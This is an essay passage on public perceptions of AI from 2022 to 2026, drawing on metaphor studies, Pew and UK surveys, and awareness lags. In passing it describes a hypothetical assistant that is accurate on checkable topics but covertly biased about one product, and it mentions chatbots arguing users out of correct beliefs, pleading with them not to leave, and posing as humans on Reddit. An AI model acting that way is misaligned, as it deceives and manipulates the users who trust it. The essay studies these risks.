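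Checking a chatbot on familiar subjects would expose an assistant as bad as Maya's, but it gives little protection against one with a hidden aim. A company could offer an assistant that is accurate about everything its users can check and biased about one product or policy that they can't. Users would learn from experience to trust it, much as the students in Experiment 3 did after four correct answers.

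## How the public picture of AI changed from 2022 to 2026

Students who were shown the right answers learned within five conversations to distrust a bad assistant. The general public gets no such feedback, and researchers can tell whether its beliefs are changing only by asking the same question repeatedly. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like…", and told them that accuracy wasn't the point.

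The researchers lost four months of data to technical problems, which left twelve monthly samples of about 1,000 people. They discarded invalid answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, and kept 11,790. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged most of them by hand into 20 main metaphors. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 2% of answers compared AI to a friend.

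None of the 20 metaphors is a salesman, an actor or a con artist. The "thief" metaphor, at 0.5%, is mostly about AI taking writers' and artists' work, not tricking its users. But the question was about how AI works, so people had no particular reason to mention deception, even though many may have known about it.

### Scoring "AI is a teacher"

To measure how humanlike each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that fills in blanks. Given "AI is a teacher", the method removes "AI" and has the model estimate how likely various words are to fill the gap. The score compares human pronouns with "it":

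score = log [ (probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it" ]

In an invented example, the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.60 and "it" a probability of 0.02. The ratio is 30, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 3.4. For "AI is a search engine", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.50, which gives a ratio of 0.02 and a score of about −3.9. The researchers counted any metaphor that scored above zero as humanlike and tracked the share of such metaphors each month.

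The share of metaphors for AI that were humanlike rose by 34% in relative terms over the period. If 20 in 100 had been humanlike at the start, about 27 would have been at the end. Comparisons to a teacher, a friend, an assistant, a child, a robot or a god became more common, while comparisons to a computer, a search engine or a mirror became rarer.

The researchers also scored how warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem, using lists of words that earlier research linked to each quality. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The warmth figure may sound larger than it is, because on a scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 would be 40%.

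The average competence score fell even though AI models improved a great deal in those months. People may have run into more errors as they used chatbots more. The fall could also be a side effect of the change in metaphors. "Computer" and "search engine" score high on competence, so the average drops when people replace them with "friend", even if nobody thinks less of AI's abilities.

A humanlike metaphor doesn't always express a belief that AI is like a person. One participant compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer", but the same reason could justify comparing it to an encyclopedia. The method scores the comparison and can miss the reason behind it. This may help explain why humanlike metaphors became more common even though people's ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness did not rise in the studies that measured them twice.

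Perceived warmth and competence predicted people's trust in AI about as well as frequency of use did, and perceived humanlikeness predicted it less well. All the measured factors together explained only 21% of the differences in trust.

### Different people every month

Cheng and colleagues recruited new people each month, so they can't show that any individual changed their mind. They also say their data can't establish what caused the trends. They recruited through the paid-study website Prolific, and each month's sample closely matched the American population on gender, ethnicity, education and age.

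Weighting a survey sample to match the population's demographics may not make its attitudes to AI representative. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, gave the same questions from its AIMS survey of attitudes to AI to 1,510 people from Prolific and to a more nationally representative sample of 1,099. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items, even after weighting to match the census. In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gap in attitudes.

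The exact percentages in the metaphor study are therefore doubtful as estimates for all Americans. The trends are more reliable, as long as Prolific users differed from other Americans in the same way throughout. Since they had more experience with AI than most people, they may have changed their metaphors earlier than the rest of the country.

The way participants were recruited may also partly explain one of the study's more surprising results, that older people trusted AI more and described it in more humanlike terms. Older people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

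### How many people have heard a lot about AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked adults how much they have heard or read about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives results from five surveys, the latest with 5,119 people.

| Survey | Heard a lot | Heard nothing | Monthly rise in "a lot" since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
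| December 2022 | 26% | 15% | |
| Early August 2023 | 33% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| August 2024 | 40% | 6% | 0.6 |
| June 2025 | 47% | 5% | 0.7 |
| February 2026 | 48% | 3% | 0.1 |

The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 22 points in 38 months, or about 0.6 points a month. The sudden slowdown at the end may not be real, because Pew changed the question in 2026. It dropped an opening sentence explaining that AI learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Without the last survey, the rise was 21 points in 30 months, or 0.7 points a month. People's idea of "a lot" may also have changed. Someone who had read three articles about AI might have felt well informed in 2022, but in 2026 might compare themselves with a colleague who uses it all day.

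Awareness of chatbots rose faster. The share of people who had heard a lot about them went from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, or about 0.9 points a month. The share who had heard nothing fell from 28% to 13%.

In 2026 Pew also asked, for the first time, what kind of AI people think of first. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), ahead of robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Scams, fraud and impersonation together came to 1%. This suggests that deception is rarely what people associate most closely with AI, but it doesn't measure how many are aware of it, since someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may also know that criminals clone voices.

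Some evidence suggests that robots used to be more prominent in people's minds. In the UK government's repeated survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people give one word that best represents how they feel about AI. "Robot" came up 228 times in 2022, 151 times in 2023 and 103 times in 2024, while "scary" rose from 292 in 2022 to 444 in 2024. These are counts, not percentages, but a change in the number of respondents couldn't explain why one word fell while the other rose.

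The metaphors Americans used for AI moved the other way, with "robot" becoming more common. But the two questions differ, since one was about feelings and the other about how AI works. Cheng and colleagues' robot category also included any robot "that tries to think", which could equally describe a chatbot or the Terminator.

### Awareness, worry and understanding

In the British survey, the share of people online who had heard of the term "artificial intelligence" rose from 89% in 2022 to 95% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. The share who said they could explain it at least partly rose more, from 57% to 66% and then 71%.

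It is less clear what they had learned. In the same 2024 survey, 71% said they knew little or nothing about how developers use data to train AI. If 71% can also partly explain AI, then at least about 42% (71 + 71 − 100) seem to have felt able to say what AI is without knowing much about how developers make it. This figure is approximate because the question about training also went to people who are rarely online.

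Both answers are people's own estimates of their knowledge. The Searchlight poll did test knowledge, but only once, so it can't show whether fewer people now think chatbots look up their answers in a database.

By 2026, 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 16% who expected a positive one, and 63% said it was advancing too quickly. About 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure. A person can hold all of these views without knowing that a chatbot can argue someone out of a correct belief or plead with them not to leave. Their worry might sensibly lead them to avoid sharing their bank details, but it wouldn't help them notice a biased recommendation.

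A Swedish survey of 1,026 people in 2024 suggests that fear of AI can exceed belief in its abilities. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected AI ever to do every type of job as well as a human. Most of those who did expect it thought it was a long way off. The two answers are compatible, since a machine might escape human control and still be bad at manual work such as plumbing. But some people probably based their first answer on films and their second on their own workplace.

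Familiarity with AI also varied by age. In Britain, 29% of people aged 18 to 34 said they could explain AI in detail, compared with 7% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older adults. But adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm both society and themselves.

### Where a lag can be calculated

Measuring how far public awareness lags behind AI requires knowing when a system came out and when people learned of it, and ChatGPT comes closest to having both dates. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. Pew's figures for people who had heard nothing about it imply that 73% of American adults had heard at least a little in July 2023, 66% in early 2024 and 80% in early 2025.

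The dip in 2024 is strange, because millions of people can't have forgotten ChatGPT in the year it was everywhere. The surveys probably differed in some other way, so the figures may be off by several points. With that caution, the arithmetic is:

- More than half of adults had heard of ChatGPT by July 2023, so the lag for half the public was under eight months.
- The last survey clearly below three-quarters was in February and March 2024, about 15 months after the release, and the first above it was a year later, at about 27 months. The lag for three-quarters was therefore probably between 15 and 27 months, although the 73% in 2023 is close enough that it could have been shorter.
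- In February 2026, nearly 39 months after the release, only 44% had heard *a lot* about chatbots. The lag for half the public to reach that level was more than 38 months.

If awareness of chatbots kept rising by 0.9 points a month, the last of these would have ended around September 2026, after about 45 months. That projection is unreliable because Pew's other series barely changed.

So the lag for the same technology is under eight months or over three years, depending on what share of people must have heard about it and how much they must have heard. Even these figures measure only when people learned that a product existed, not when they learned that such a product could deceive them.

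No survey series lets us estimate how far public belief trails the AI abilities that matter most here. Researchers documented language models passing as human in text in 2024 or 2025, depending on which version of the Turing test one accepts, but no repeated survey seems to have asked the public whether AI can do this. No repeated survey seems to have covered AI's ability to persuade people either, and the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters only came out in 2026.

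Which?'s *Deepfake phone calls* describes a January 2025 survey in which a quarter of British consumers said they had received a call with a faked voice in the past year. Hiya, which sells call-blocking services, commissioned the survey. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was fake, so the survey would have missed the most convincing fakes and may have counted some real callers on bad lines. This single survey measured people's experience of faked calls, not their knowledge of what voice cloning can do.

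Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of American adults used chatbots for company and 10% for emotional support or advice. These figures come from one survey, and many people who would never use a companion chatbot know that others do.

AIMS ran in 2021, 2023 and 2024, but it mostly covers sentient AI and how people think society should treat it. In the representative 2024 sample, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% did not and 38% were unsure. The lag for this belief can't be calculated because nobody can say whether, or when, machines became sentient. If none has, the 17% credit machines with something they don't have, and the lag is negative. The same can happen with other abilities, as when ELIZA's users believed that it understood them.

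A few newer surveys might eventually help measure how far beliefs about AI deception trail what AI can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has run two waves of a survey about awareness and experience of specific uses of AI, according to Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*. Such questions are more useful for measuring the lag than questions about AI in general, but people can know where organisations use AI without knowing how well it can mislead people. DSIT, the British government's technology department, started another survey in November 2025 and has only one year of results.

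A useful survey would ask people every six months questions such as "Could a computer program phone you in a relative's voice without your noticing?" It should also ask about things AI can't yet do, to identify people who say yes to everything. Experts could answer alongside the public, as they do in the panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, though that panel's questions are about AI's progress and its effect on society.

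### Why beliefs might change slowly

It's unclear whether beliefs about AI have changed slowly. Americans' metaphors for AI shifted noticeably in 16 months, and the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though the two surveys worded the question slightly differently. But beliefs about how chatbots work seem slower to change, since the database answer was still the most popular nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

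One plausible but untested reason is that many people judge AI by an old or free version they tried once. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and 45% of these non-users give distrust of the information as a major reason. Someone who gave up after a few silly answers in 2023 has had little chance to find out that the answers improved. Two-thirds of non-users say they are unlikely to start in the next year. But Pew's figures don't show how many of them ever tried a chatbot, or which one. Researchers could test the idea by giving some people a current model for a month and others a model from two years earlier, then asking both groups to predict what AI can do.

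Another explanation is that people rarely see the mistakes. The experiments with the consistently wrong assistant support this for individuals, but nobody has tested whether it holds back beliefs across a whole population.

The problem is probably worse for deception than for ordinary errors, because people don't notice a successful impersonation. The members of r/ChangeMyView learned about the bots only because the moderators told them. People may not know when they are reading AI output, as 10% of Americans told Pew they weren't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results.

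Critics of the media often blame journalists' use of words like "thinks" and "decides" to describe AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested how such language affects public perceptions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They edited seven or eight pages of published articles into two versions, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't. The first included the statement that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models and others about systems that recommend films and products.

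Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Among the 815 who passed a reading test, the wording made little difference to their answers. The statistical analysis gave evidence that any immediate effect is small or absent, which is a stronger result than failing to find one.

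Another 97 of the participants read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their views changed substantially, and they also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. So an article's subject seems to matter much more than whether its author writes that AI "thinks".

The experiment's result makes it less likely that journalists' choice of verbs caused the rise in humanlike metaphors, but it covered only one sitting, and years of such language might still have an effect. It also shows that reading can change people's views quickly. None of the questions concerned deception, so the experiment can't show whether news stories help people recognise it. Heavy coverage of catastrophes might make people more frightened of AI without teaching them anything about a chatbot that flatters them, but nobody has tested this.

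Many people may not be interested in AI. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than gave any other, while only 29% gave not knowing how to use them. People who never use a chatbot may see no reason to make the effort to keep up with AI, though whether indifference slows learning is untested. Avoiding chatbots doesn't protect people from deception by AI, because they can still get a call from a cloned voice.
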